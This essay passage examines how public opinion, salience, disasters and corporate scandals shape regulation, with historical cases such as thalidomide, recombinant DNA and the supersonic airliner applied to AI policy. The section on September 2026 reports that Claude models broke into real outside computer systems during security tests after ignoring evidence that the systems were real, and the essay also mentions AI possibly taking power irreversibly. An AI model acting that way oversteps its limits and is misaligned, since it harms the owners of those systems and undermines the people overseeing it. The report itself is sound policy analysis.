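Case studies can't show how common this is. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education, across the US states. A national poll reaches too few people in a small state to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated how people of each age, race, sex and level of education answered, then weighted the estimates by each group's share of the state's population. They then checked whether each state had the policy that most of its people wanted.

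State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, no better than chance. Yet states where a policy was more popular were clearly more likely to have it. Both can be true. Suppose that 55% of people in one state and 70% in another favour a policy, and that legislators act only when support passes 60%. The second state adopts the policy and the first does not, so legislators are responding to opinion even though those in the first state are going against a majority.

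Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the strongest influences on whether states followed majority opinion. States did so more often on issues that received more attention. This supports Culpepper's thesis with a very different kind of evidence. The finding does not prove that attention changed legislators' minds, because newspapers also cover a bill more when it is about to pass.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examines 2,364 issues from four decades of American politics on which most businesses agreed and the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business association, took a public position. Smith found that the issues that united businesses also tended to interest voters and divide the parties, so legislators had to consider what their constituents thought. The Chamber won fairly often, but its success rose and fell with the public mood and the balance of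 parties in Congress.

Smith studied only issues on which business was united, so he could not directly compare them with the narrower favours that one company or industry seeks for itself. Public opinion may matter least for those favours. If all the large AI developers opposed a licensing law, the fight would probably make the news, and voters would have some influence on it. An exemption that helped only one developer might pass without anyone noticing.

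### Whose opinion counts

Legislators may follow some people's opinions more than others'. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), gathered 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They counted the powerful interest groups on each side and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

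Taken separately, the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups all predicted policy. Gilens and Page then put all three into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A change had an 18% chance of happening when one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% whatever middle-income people thought. Several news outlets reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not said so.

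The political scientist Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the figure for middle-income people is unreliable. Their views correlated with those of the affluent at 0.78, even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, so the model had few disagreements with which to separate the two groups' influence. Bashir simulated data in which middle-income people had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of his trials, the method still produced estimates showing that they had practically no influence.

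Bashir also found that middle-income people got their way in 47% of the 185 cases where the two groups disagreed. In *When Do the Rich Win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien similarly found that the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that even when the groups differ in how strongly they support a policy, they usually rank policies in a similar order. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if legislators listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied in 2015 that such "democracy by coincidence" is insufficient. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no protection when the two groups disagree.

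The middle class's 47% win rate in disagreements may exaggerate its influence. The government made no full change in 1,191 of the 1,779 cases, or about two-thirds, and Bashir notes that when the groups disagreed, middle-income people were more likely to prefer no change. Suppose they preferred it in 60% of the disagreements, and nobody's opinion had any effect. They would still win (0.6 × 0.67) + (0.4 × 0.33), or about 53% of the time, because most policies stay as they are. A result of 47% would then suggest that the affluent had somewhat more influence, though their advantage would be far smaller than the estimates of 0.76 and 0.03 imply. With only 185 disagreements, the gap between 47% and 53% could also be due to chance.

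For AI, this tendency to leave policy alone may matter more than the argument about income. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. This helps developers who want no new rules and makes it harder for voters to get safety tests. Gilens and Page's result for interest groups has also held up better than their result for the middle class. However, Bashir doubts that an individual business group has more influence than a membership group such as a union, because much of the business groups' combined influence in the data came from there being so many of them.

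Neither side in this dispute has tested quiet politics directly. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so the 1,779 questions include few of the obscure rules over which Culpepper would expect the public to have the least influence.

### Should advocates raise the salience of AI?

*Seductive Salience*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that campaigners for AI safety often should not seek public attention, even if attention weakens business. Leicht expects that once AI becomes a leading political issue, decisions about it will depend less on the technology than on how voters feel about the economy and big companies. If unemployment rises for some unrelated reason, he thinks people will blame AI and politicians will choose whatever proposal fits their existing message. His example is a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members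 of Congress, which he considers so badly designed that even sympathetic people defend it only as a way to send a message.

Leicht's advice depends on how precisely a policy must be designed. Large payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI could not pass without strong public pressure, so supporters have to accept public attention and prepare good proposals in advance. Attention also works well for blocking a bill, since opponents need only agree that they dislike it. But he thinks frontier safety rules can do more harm than good if they are slightly wrong. For example, a heavy-handed rule might lead developers to use their most powerful models only inside their own companies, where democratic governments would have less influence over them. He would prefer experts from industry and the safety movement to settle such rules before the public takes much interest. He also suggests that both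 sides use their political spending to keep politicians away from the subject for a while.

Leicht admits he is troubled by the objection that this would delay the public's say. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution during their term and let voters judge the record afterwards. But voters can only judge a record they know about, and if negotiators keep the subject out of politics, most voters will have little idea what their representatives agreed to or gave up.

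Culpepper argues the opposite, though he writes about business in general rather than AI. His theory implies that private talks between AI developers and safety experts would favour the developers, because they hold most of the information and officials are used to deferring to them. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made a similar argument half a century earlier. He thought business groups tend to win when a conflict stays small and out of sight, which gives the losing side a reason to draw more people into it.

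Leicht anticipates the objection that developers will refuse to compromise and spend heavily to prevent regulation. He concedes that if they do, advocates have good reason to raise the salience of AI. But he denies that the situation resembles the old campaigns against tobacco companies, because AI safety advocates are well funded and already have access to policymakers. He also thinks developers should prefer a moderate law now to a harsh one later.

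The last of these points relies on the public attention that Leicht wants to postpone. Developers have that reason to compromise only if they believe voters may soon demand something worse, so campaigners who make this believable help the negotiators, even if their own proposals are crude. Leicht partly accepts this, since he describes populism as a "forcing function" for compromise, but he wants advocates to use the threat without hastening it. That may be hard, because a threat becomes less convincing if nobody ever carries it out. AI was also already a visible election issue in the United States by late 2026, so advocates there could hope only to keep particular rules from drawing public attention.

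The evidence for the benefits of public attention, from Lax and Phillips, Smith, and Culpepper, is better than the evidence for its harms. Leicht's claim that quiet negotiation produces more precise rules is plausible, and the American limit on executive pay shows how a law written under public attention can go wrong. But the Peters Committee also negotiated quietly and changed very little, and experts can agree on a precise rule that requires almost nothing of the companies it covers.

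To decide between the two positions, researchers would need to compare AI rules that legislatures settled with little news coverage to rules they settled with a lot. They could count how many requirements survived developers' objections across successive drafts. Independent engineers could judge whether each final rule would catch the danger its drafters had in mind, and researchers could later check whether legislators had repealed or rewritten it. Culpepper's theory predicts that developers' objections will succeed more often when there is little coverage. Leicht would expect engineers to find the heavily covered rules less likely to catch the intended danger, and legislators to change those rules more often.

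A simple comparison could mislead, because legislators may settle easy matters quietly and fight in public over hard ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by adapting Snyder and Strömberg's method for studying Congress and comparing state legislators whose districts get more or less political news for reasons unrelated to AI. Knowing what developers offer in private would also help. If their offers improve whenever polls show voters becoming more concerned, advocates have good reason to keep AI in the news while they negotiate. If developers offer just as much when public interest is low, advocates could follow Leicht's advice at less risk.

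## Do accidents and scandals make up for weak demand for prevention?

Campaigners have limited power to keep a risk in the news, and many voters start to care about a danger only after it has hurt someone. A government may therefore win more votes by waiting for the harm and paying for the damage than by preventing it. Political scientists have tested this idea on floods, storms and earthquakes, because governments can prepare for these disasters but have no control over when they strike.

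### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They started from all 3,141 counties in the United States and left out only Alaska, which does not report votes by county. Relief spending went mostly to individuals after a disaster, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending paid for flood defences, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes. In simplified form, their equation was:

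vote = county + year + (*β*₁ × damage) + (*β*₂ × relief) + (*β*₃ × preparedness) + (*β*₄ × previous vote)

The vote is measured as the share won by the president's party in each county. The county term, or fixed effect, accounts for whatever stays the same in a county, such as a position on a floodplain or a long loyalty to one party. The year term accounts for anything that affected the whole country at one election, such as a recession. With both terms included, the regression tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual. Healy and Malhotra measured damage and spending per person over the three years before each election, on a logarithmic scale.

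Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending. The coefficient was 0.454, which means that raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient for preparedness spending was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But they could reject the hypothesis that voters rewarded the two kinds of spending equally.

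Preparedness spending still saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in this spending reduced later damage by 0.105%. Disasters did about $47 billion of damage per election cycle, so the extra 1% prevented about $49.4 million of damage and cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar saved roughly $7.37 in a single cycle, and about $15 once they counted later cycles and allowed for interest and wear. These figures are averages over past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to pay for the most urgent work first.

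From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For each dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of the 5 cents went to fire department grants that had more to do with terrorism. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief than others but no more preparedness money, which suggests that politicians understood that relief won votes.

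### Why preparedness might win no votes

Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations. They found that relief and preparedness spending in the last year before an election had about the same effects as spending over three years, which is evidence against the idea that voters reward only recent spending. Voters' failure to notice small projects doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because large preparedness programmes won no more votes than small ones.

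Voters might also fail to connect a flood defence with the president who paid for it, because its benefits arrive after he has left office. Healy and Malhotra tested this on projects begun and finished within one presidential term, and found no reward for those either. This test is weaker than the others, because a levee finished in three years may not face a serious flood for another twenty.

The best-supported explanation is that voters reward money they personally receive. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. Almost all preparedness spending is collective. Only 0.4% went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness if they were paid for it directly. A safety test that keeps a dangerous AI model off the market has the same political disadvantage, because nobody receives anything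 they can see.

Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not check whether voters had heard about the preparedness spending. They also did not test whether voters struggle to imagine the damage that a levee prevented.

### Do voters reject prevention or fail to notice it?

Healy and Malhotra concluded from voting data that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but they had no direct measure of what people wanted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short report a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% said they would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Respondents again put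 prevention first in a second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19.

Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures solely about preparing for natural disasters before voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. This is a small sample, and supporters timed some of the measures to follow a disaster.

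These findings are consistent with Healy and Malhotra's if voters want prevention but seldom learn who provided it. Survey respondents were told what each governor had spent, and a ballot measure also shows voters the spending. In an ordinary election, voters would have to look it up themselves, which rationally ignorant voters don't do.

Politicians may make this worse by misjudging what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. They found that the public cared equally about preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a new flood defence, so her voters never hear of it and never reward it, which seems to confirm her belief. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors,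 told officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash against a prevention project is unlikely if it has support from both parties, wastes no money and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent.

Explaining the benefits of prevention does seem to raise support for it, though only modestly. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People given no extra information put an average of about $44 million into preparedness. Others first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more. Living through a disaster apparently did not teach people that prevention saves money.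 Those who had been through one were no keener on preparedness than those who had not, whether Bechtel and Mannino used people's own accounts or records of damage in their county.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) showed mathematically that even rational voters could refuse to reward prevention. In its model, voters do not know how likely a disaster is or whether a politician is corrupt, and corrupt politicians can profit from prevention contracts. Suppose that a flood defence is worth building in one town out of four, and that 80% of politicians are honest and build only where it is needed, while the rest are corrupt and build everywhere. Out of 100 politicians, 20 honest and 20 corrupt ones build. A voter who sees construction begin should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that her mayor is corrupt from 20% to 50%. An honest mayor who foresees this may leave a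 necessary defence unbuilt to protect his reputation, and voters may re-elect him even though they know that politicians generally build too little.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) tested part of this reasoning in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Villagers chose between imaginary parliamentary candidates with different records on floods. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts, but valued the two about equally when told that the efforts had worked. They seem to have doubted that preparedness would work, which fits Gailmard and Patty's model. However, Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption caused the doubt, so the model may be right that voters are uncertain but wrong about the reason.

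Most of this evidence suggests that voters have a latent demand for prevention. That is encouraging for people who want AI regulated, but preventive measures for AI are harder for voters to judge. Engineers can calculate how much water a levee will hold back, whereas nobody can say with similar confidence how many disasters a compulsory model test would prevent. Voters may also suspect that a large developer supports testing because small competitors cannot afford it.

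### What a shock changes

A disaster gives voters information they lacked before. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside a politician's control can move votes even if voters are perfectly rational, because the events reveal something about the politician. A flood, for example, shows whether the levees were good. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether the government had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and these views were related to opposition to the mayor.

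Shocks also draw public attention, at least for a while. In 1972 Anthony Downs, the economist behind the idea of rational ignorance, described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people enthusiastically demand a solution. Many become discouraged or bored as they learn what it would cost and who would have to make sacrifices, and attention shifts to a newer problem. Downs added that the agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm usually outlast it, so a short burst of attention can have lasting effects.

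Something similar happened in New Orleans after Katrina. Healy and Malhotra report that late in 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of voters called flood protection their top concern. The change from "top two" to "top" exaggerates the drop but is unlikely to account for all of it. In California, experts had been calling the state's levees a time bomb since before Katrina. Voters there approved $4.1 billion for flood control in November 2006, after supporters reminded them of the hurricane on the ballot paper.

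In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called such shocks focusing events. They are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland found that their effect depends on who is ready to use them. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Healy and Malhotra found that ordinary disaster damage did not lead to more preparedness spending in a county, so the typical disaster probably isn't a focusing event.

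Even when a law outlasts public attention, the work it requires can fall behind schedule. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of flood defences, which it planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the defences were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

Legislators sometimes learn more from a disaster than their voters do. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts, and that the change lasted. These members also lost votes at later elections. Most of those who changed held safe seats, which suggests that politicians may need some protection from voters to act on what they learn from a disaster.

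### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

Accidents with a technology usually involve a company that the public can blame. In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), Pepper Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can break business's hold over quiet politics. One of their examples is Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906), which exposed filthy conditions in American meatpacking. Lee told Simon in *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that about 200 food safety bills had died in Congress before the novel appeared, and that a law followed within months. The birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide similarly led to a change in American medicines law in 1962.

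Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal makes people angry and reduces a complicated subject to one simple story that everyone hears at once. Someone with a proposal then has to act while the opportunity lasts. The example they use to show this began with a Senate hearing on the 2008 financial crisis.

In April 2010, the Dodd-Frank bill to regulate American banks was stuck in the Senate. Republicans were using the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote, to win weaker rules. The financial crisis had cost millions of people their jobs or homes, but by then much of the public's anger had lost its focus. Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, chaired a subcommittee that could demand documents, and he used that power to get two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Culpepper told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that the bank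 expected nobody to read so many. Levin's staff went through them and found employees insulting an investment that the bank was selling to its own clients. The investment contained risky mortgage debt, which Goldman expected to lose value and wanted to get rid of.

On 27 April Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours. He read some of the emails to David Viniar, the chief financial officer, and asked whether Viniar felt anything on hearing them. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), Viniar replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email." The filibuster collapsed within days, and Dodd-Frank became law within three months, with tougher limits on banks trading for their own profit. Culpepper and Lee stress that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill. Republicans still disliked it but did not want to appear on television defending Goldman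 Sachs.

The timing supports this account but doesn't prove it, because voters were already angry about the crisis, Democrats held a large majority, and the federal markets regulator had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing. Culpepper and Lee have better evidence that scandals affect opinion. They surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries and gave a randomly chosen group real news articles about a scandal. Reading the articles quite consistently increased support for regulating business. Stories about individual victims had little more effect than a plain account of what the company had done, though Lee had expected them to work best.

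Once the anger has passed, companies try to recover what they lost. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed five years later. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, found one way to slow this down. After technology companies began weakening the privacy law he had helped to pass in 2018, he wrote a stricter one that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it in 2020.

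It also helps to have a bill ready, as the European Union did when Edward Snowden's leaks appeared in June 2013. Days earlier, its draft privacy law had been in trouble, with more than 3,000 proposed amendments, many of them from Silicon Valley. But in March 2014 only ten members of the European Parliament voted against it. American privacy advocates had no bill before Congress when the leaks appeared. By the time officials had drafted one, the government was trying to repair its relations with technology companies, and the proposal failed.

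### A scandal that changed little

FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly used customers' money to gamble through another company he owned. The fraud was easy to understand and had an obvious culprit. More than 70% of Americans told Culpepper and Lee that they knew little about cryptocurrency, so few had a settled opinion that might have stopped them from learning something new. By the logic of *Billionaire Backlash*, the scandal should have led to strict rules.

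Americans agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty but disagreed about what had gone wrong. Left-leaning news outlets blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones blamed a dishonest man who had donated heavily to Democrats. Prospect reports that 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans thought a lack of regulation had caused the collapse. Among people who had heard the news from an outlet on their own side, the figures were 42% and 12%. Legislators faced no united public demand that they would have been embarrassed to resist.

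Scandals have even less effect where people have already made up their minds. In 2015 journalists revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s, although the company later stressed how uncertain the science was. When Culpepper and Lee showed people this story years afterwards, Europeans and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans' views hardly changed.

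Lee concedes that the average effect of all corporate scandals might be small, and perhaps not even positive. He and Culpepper studied how scandals can work, so their book doesn't show how often they do. Prospect also points out that the book's most convincing cases are at least ten years old, and that people now share fewer sources of news. The recent FTX case supports this worry.

Reform driven by anger can produce poor rules, and Anton Leicht fears it would do so for AI. Culpepper accepts this. He told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that governments almost inevitably regulate too much after a scandal and then remove the rules that work badly. He thinks this is better than waiting for an ideal policy, because the side with the most money usually decides what counts as ideal. Kempf objected that governments often add new rules to bad ones instead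 of repealing them. Dodd-Frank shows another problem with fixing rules later, since the companies that ask for a rule's removal may be the ones it was restraining.

### AI in September 2026

In that June 2026 interview, Culpepper said an AI disaster, such as a financial crash or an attack that shut down hospitals, could set off a larger reaction than any scandal in the book. Three months later, a resignation drew the public's attention instead.

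On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said their own staff believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views two days later (Forlini, 2026).

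Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's spread. Coxon was hard to dismiss as a salesman because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received his shares in the company. Few employees can be expected to give up so much, which is one reason campaigners want legal protection for those who speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, also publicly agreed with him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that current models posed no such threat, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

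The warning also came after a summer of real incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real. OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* linked both companies' disclosures to the concern about Coxon's departure, and Coxon called such events "warning shots".

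Politicians reacted within days. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats loudly demanding new rules. Some lawmakers suggested a select committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders held briefings on its dangers. The Annenberg survey from February and March shows that demand for regulation predated the resignation, so the resignation probably did more to draw attention to AI than to change people's minds. Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors fund to oppose strict regulation, had recently almost stopped spending, but a campaigner quoted by The New Republic attributed this to voters' anger about data centres as well as AI.

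The September events lacked several things the Goldman hearing had that help a scandal lead to a law. Levin had emails showing what a bank had done to its clients, while Coxon had a forecast and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. The break-ins were real, but they did not injure a large number of people, and Anthropic disclosed its own cases before anyone could expose them. Levin also had a bill waiting for a vote. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, but an ordinary voter could do little with that suggestion, and Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do.

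Attention to AI outlasted the first week. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and on 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. AI was still an issue at the November elections, but the warning about extinction featured much less in the campaign. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the subjects on which candidates campaigned. No federal law to restrain the most capable models had passed by the elections, so it is too early to count September 2026 among the shocks that led to reform.

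### When there is no later vote

After Katrina, the financial crisis and thalidomide, the countries affected still had voters, legislatures and courts, so people could find out what had gone wrong, punish some of those responsible and prepare for the next time. In a comment on Econlib (2008), David J. Balan guessed that politicians gain a lot from prevention once a disaster has happened, but he thought it a problem that some possible disasters now threaten the whole earth. A society cannot wait for one of those to build support for prevention.

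Smaller accidents could teach voters to want prevention, but only if they happen before the catastrophe and resemble it closely enough. An AI model that breaks into a company's computers during a test may be such a warning, but people may also conclude that AI accidents are minor and that developers can fix them. Bechtel and Mannino's results suggest that living through a disaster does not by itself make people want prevention, so someone would have to explain what the accident could have led to and which precautions would have stopped it.

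Elections deter politicians from neglecting a danger because voters can remove them afterwards. If an AI system killed everyone, or took power in a way that people could not reverse, no such election would follow. A politician who cares only about keeping office would have no more electoral reason to prevent this than to prevent a flood due after she retires. Voters could give her a reason only by punishing her for the risk before the harm occurred.

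## What restrained earlier dangerous technologies?

People have sometimes restrained a technology before it did the worst harm they feared. In the six well-known cases below, those who acted ranged from one government scientist to a crowd of about 750,000, which got the least of what it asked for.

| Technology | Who acted | What power they had | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | A drug reviewer, then Congress | Withholding approval; changing the law | Almost none, then intense | The drug stayed off the market, and a stricter law followed in 1962 |
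| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, a federal funder and a city council | Pausing their own work; setting conditions and local rules | High in one city | Research continued under safety rules |
| Supersonic airliner, United States | Campaigners, then Congress | Congress paid for the project | Low until 1970, then high | Congress stopped paying in 1971 |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe | Shoppers, supermarkets and ministers | Choosing what to buy, stock and approve | High | Ingredients left the shelves, and approvals stopped for five years |
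| Nuclear weapons | The freeze movement | None that bound the government | Very high | No freeze, and disputed influence on arms talks |
| Nuclear power, United States | Local objectors, courts, regulators and electricity companies | Suing, licensing and cancelling orders | Local, then national after 1979 | New orders stopped for decades |

### Thalidomide

In 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in dozens of countries. Doctors abroad were giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just become one of the agency's handful of medical officers. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept refusing to approve the drug while the company sent more material and pressed her to change her mind. About a year later, according to FDA's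 *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies.

If Kelsey had done nothing, the drug would have gone on sale. As Clarke explains in *50 Years*, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. Kelsey had some grounds for suspicion, because German journals had reported nerve inflammation in long-term users, but the American public knew of no danger and put no pressure on anyone. Her power to refuse came from a 1938 law, which Congress passed after an earlier scandal in which a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans.

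Her power also had a large gap, since it covered sales but hardly applied to trials. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that while the application was pending, Richardson-Merrell gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets, which the doctors passed on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported having babies with deformities.

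Congress closed the gap only after the public took notice. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for tighter drug laws for two years, but few of his colleagues had listened. In July 1962 he told the press about thalidomide to revive his bill. The Washington Post reported what Kelsey had done, and Congress passed the bill that year. New drugs now needed FDA approval before they could be sold. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, give the agency their plans for human trials, and report side effects promptly.

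A reviewer of AI models would have a harder job than Kelsey did. She was judging a fixed chemical, and pharmacologists broadly agreed on what a safety study should look like. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, and its developer can alter it after release. The proof that Kelsey was right came from countries that had sold the drug first, but the worst AI accidents might not stay within the country that took the risk. The tablets handed out during the review are a closer parallel to AI, because a developer can also use a powerful model inside the company before any outsider has approved it.

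### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe, and researchers agreed to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and settled the terms for resuming them. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. Its influence came mainly from its grants, which paid for much of the research, as it was not a regulator.

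Ordinary people had almost no part in this until Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A local weekly newspaper reported on the plan, and the city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that in July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous kinds of experiment. The council also created a board of residents to study the question. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

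The board's members included a physician, a clerk from a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under conditions. The city's rules were stricter than the national guidelines. For example, laboratory technicians as well as scientists had to be represented on the committees that oversaw the work, according to the National Library of Medicine.

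The crowds probably mattered, because a single vote decided the moratorium. But they came from one city, and once the board existed it could work without them. The epidemic people feared never happened. The precautions may have prevented it, or the danger may always have been small, and one city's history is not enough to tell which.

The biologists of 1975 were easier to restrain than AI developers are. There were few of them, most worked at universities that needed federal grants, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. AI developers have paying customers, and rivals who would gain if only some developers paused. Cambridge could inspect a laboratory within its borders, but a city that refuses to host a data centre has no control over the models its residents use.

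### The supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed federal money to an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Such an aircraft trails a shock wave that people hear as an explosion, or sonic boom, along a path tens of miles wide. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) lists the three dangers Kennedy told Congress about: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept. He wanted to be able to redirect or end the project if they arose.

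By 1969 all three had arisen, but the project continued. The government had tested the sonic booms on Oklahoma City in 1964, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and over a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with them. President Nixon commissioned two reviews. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended ending the contracts. His administration tried to keep the reviews confidential, and he went ahead, saying that the United States had to lead the world in air transport, although one of his review panels had concluded that the Concorde, the British and French rival, might not be viable.

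The main campaign against the supersonic airliner was the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, founded in 1967 by William Shurcliff, who worked in the administration of a particle accelerator, and the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and addressed its newsletters on a machine he had built from wood and rubber bands. The league reached about 4,000 members, a tiny fraction of the people whom the booms would have disturbed. Nearly all of those people left the work to others, as Mancur Olson's theory predicts, but Shurcliff cared enough to do it, and his work gave newspapers across the country maps of where the booms would fall.

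Information alone did not persuade Congress to stop the funding. A congressman had pressed the government into releasing one set of reviews by late 1969, but the funding still passed easily. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson represented Washington State, where Boeing was to build the airliner, and chaired committees through which they could help or punish other senators. In 1970 campaigners made the airliner an issue in the congressional elections, and that December the Senate voted 52–41 against the funding. An aide to Magnuson explained that trading votes works only when the subject isn't "a glaring national issue", which is close to Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

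In March 1971 the House also voted against funding the U.S. supersonic transport, by 215 to 204, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. The Senate rejected the funding again that month by 51 to 46. In May it refused by a wider margin to revive the project, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971).

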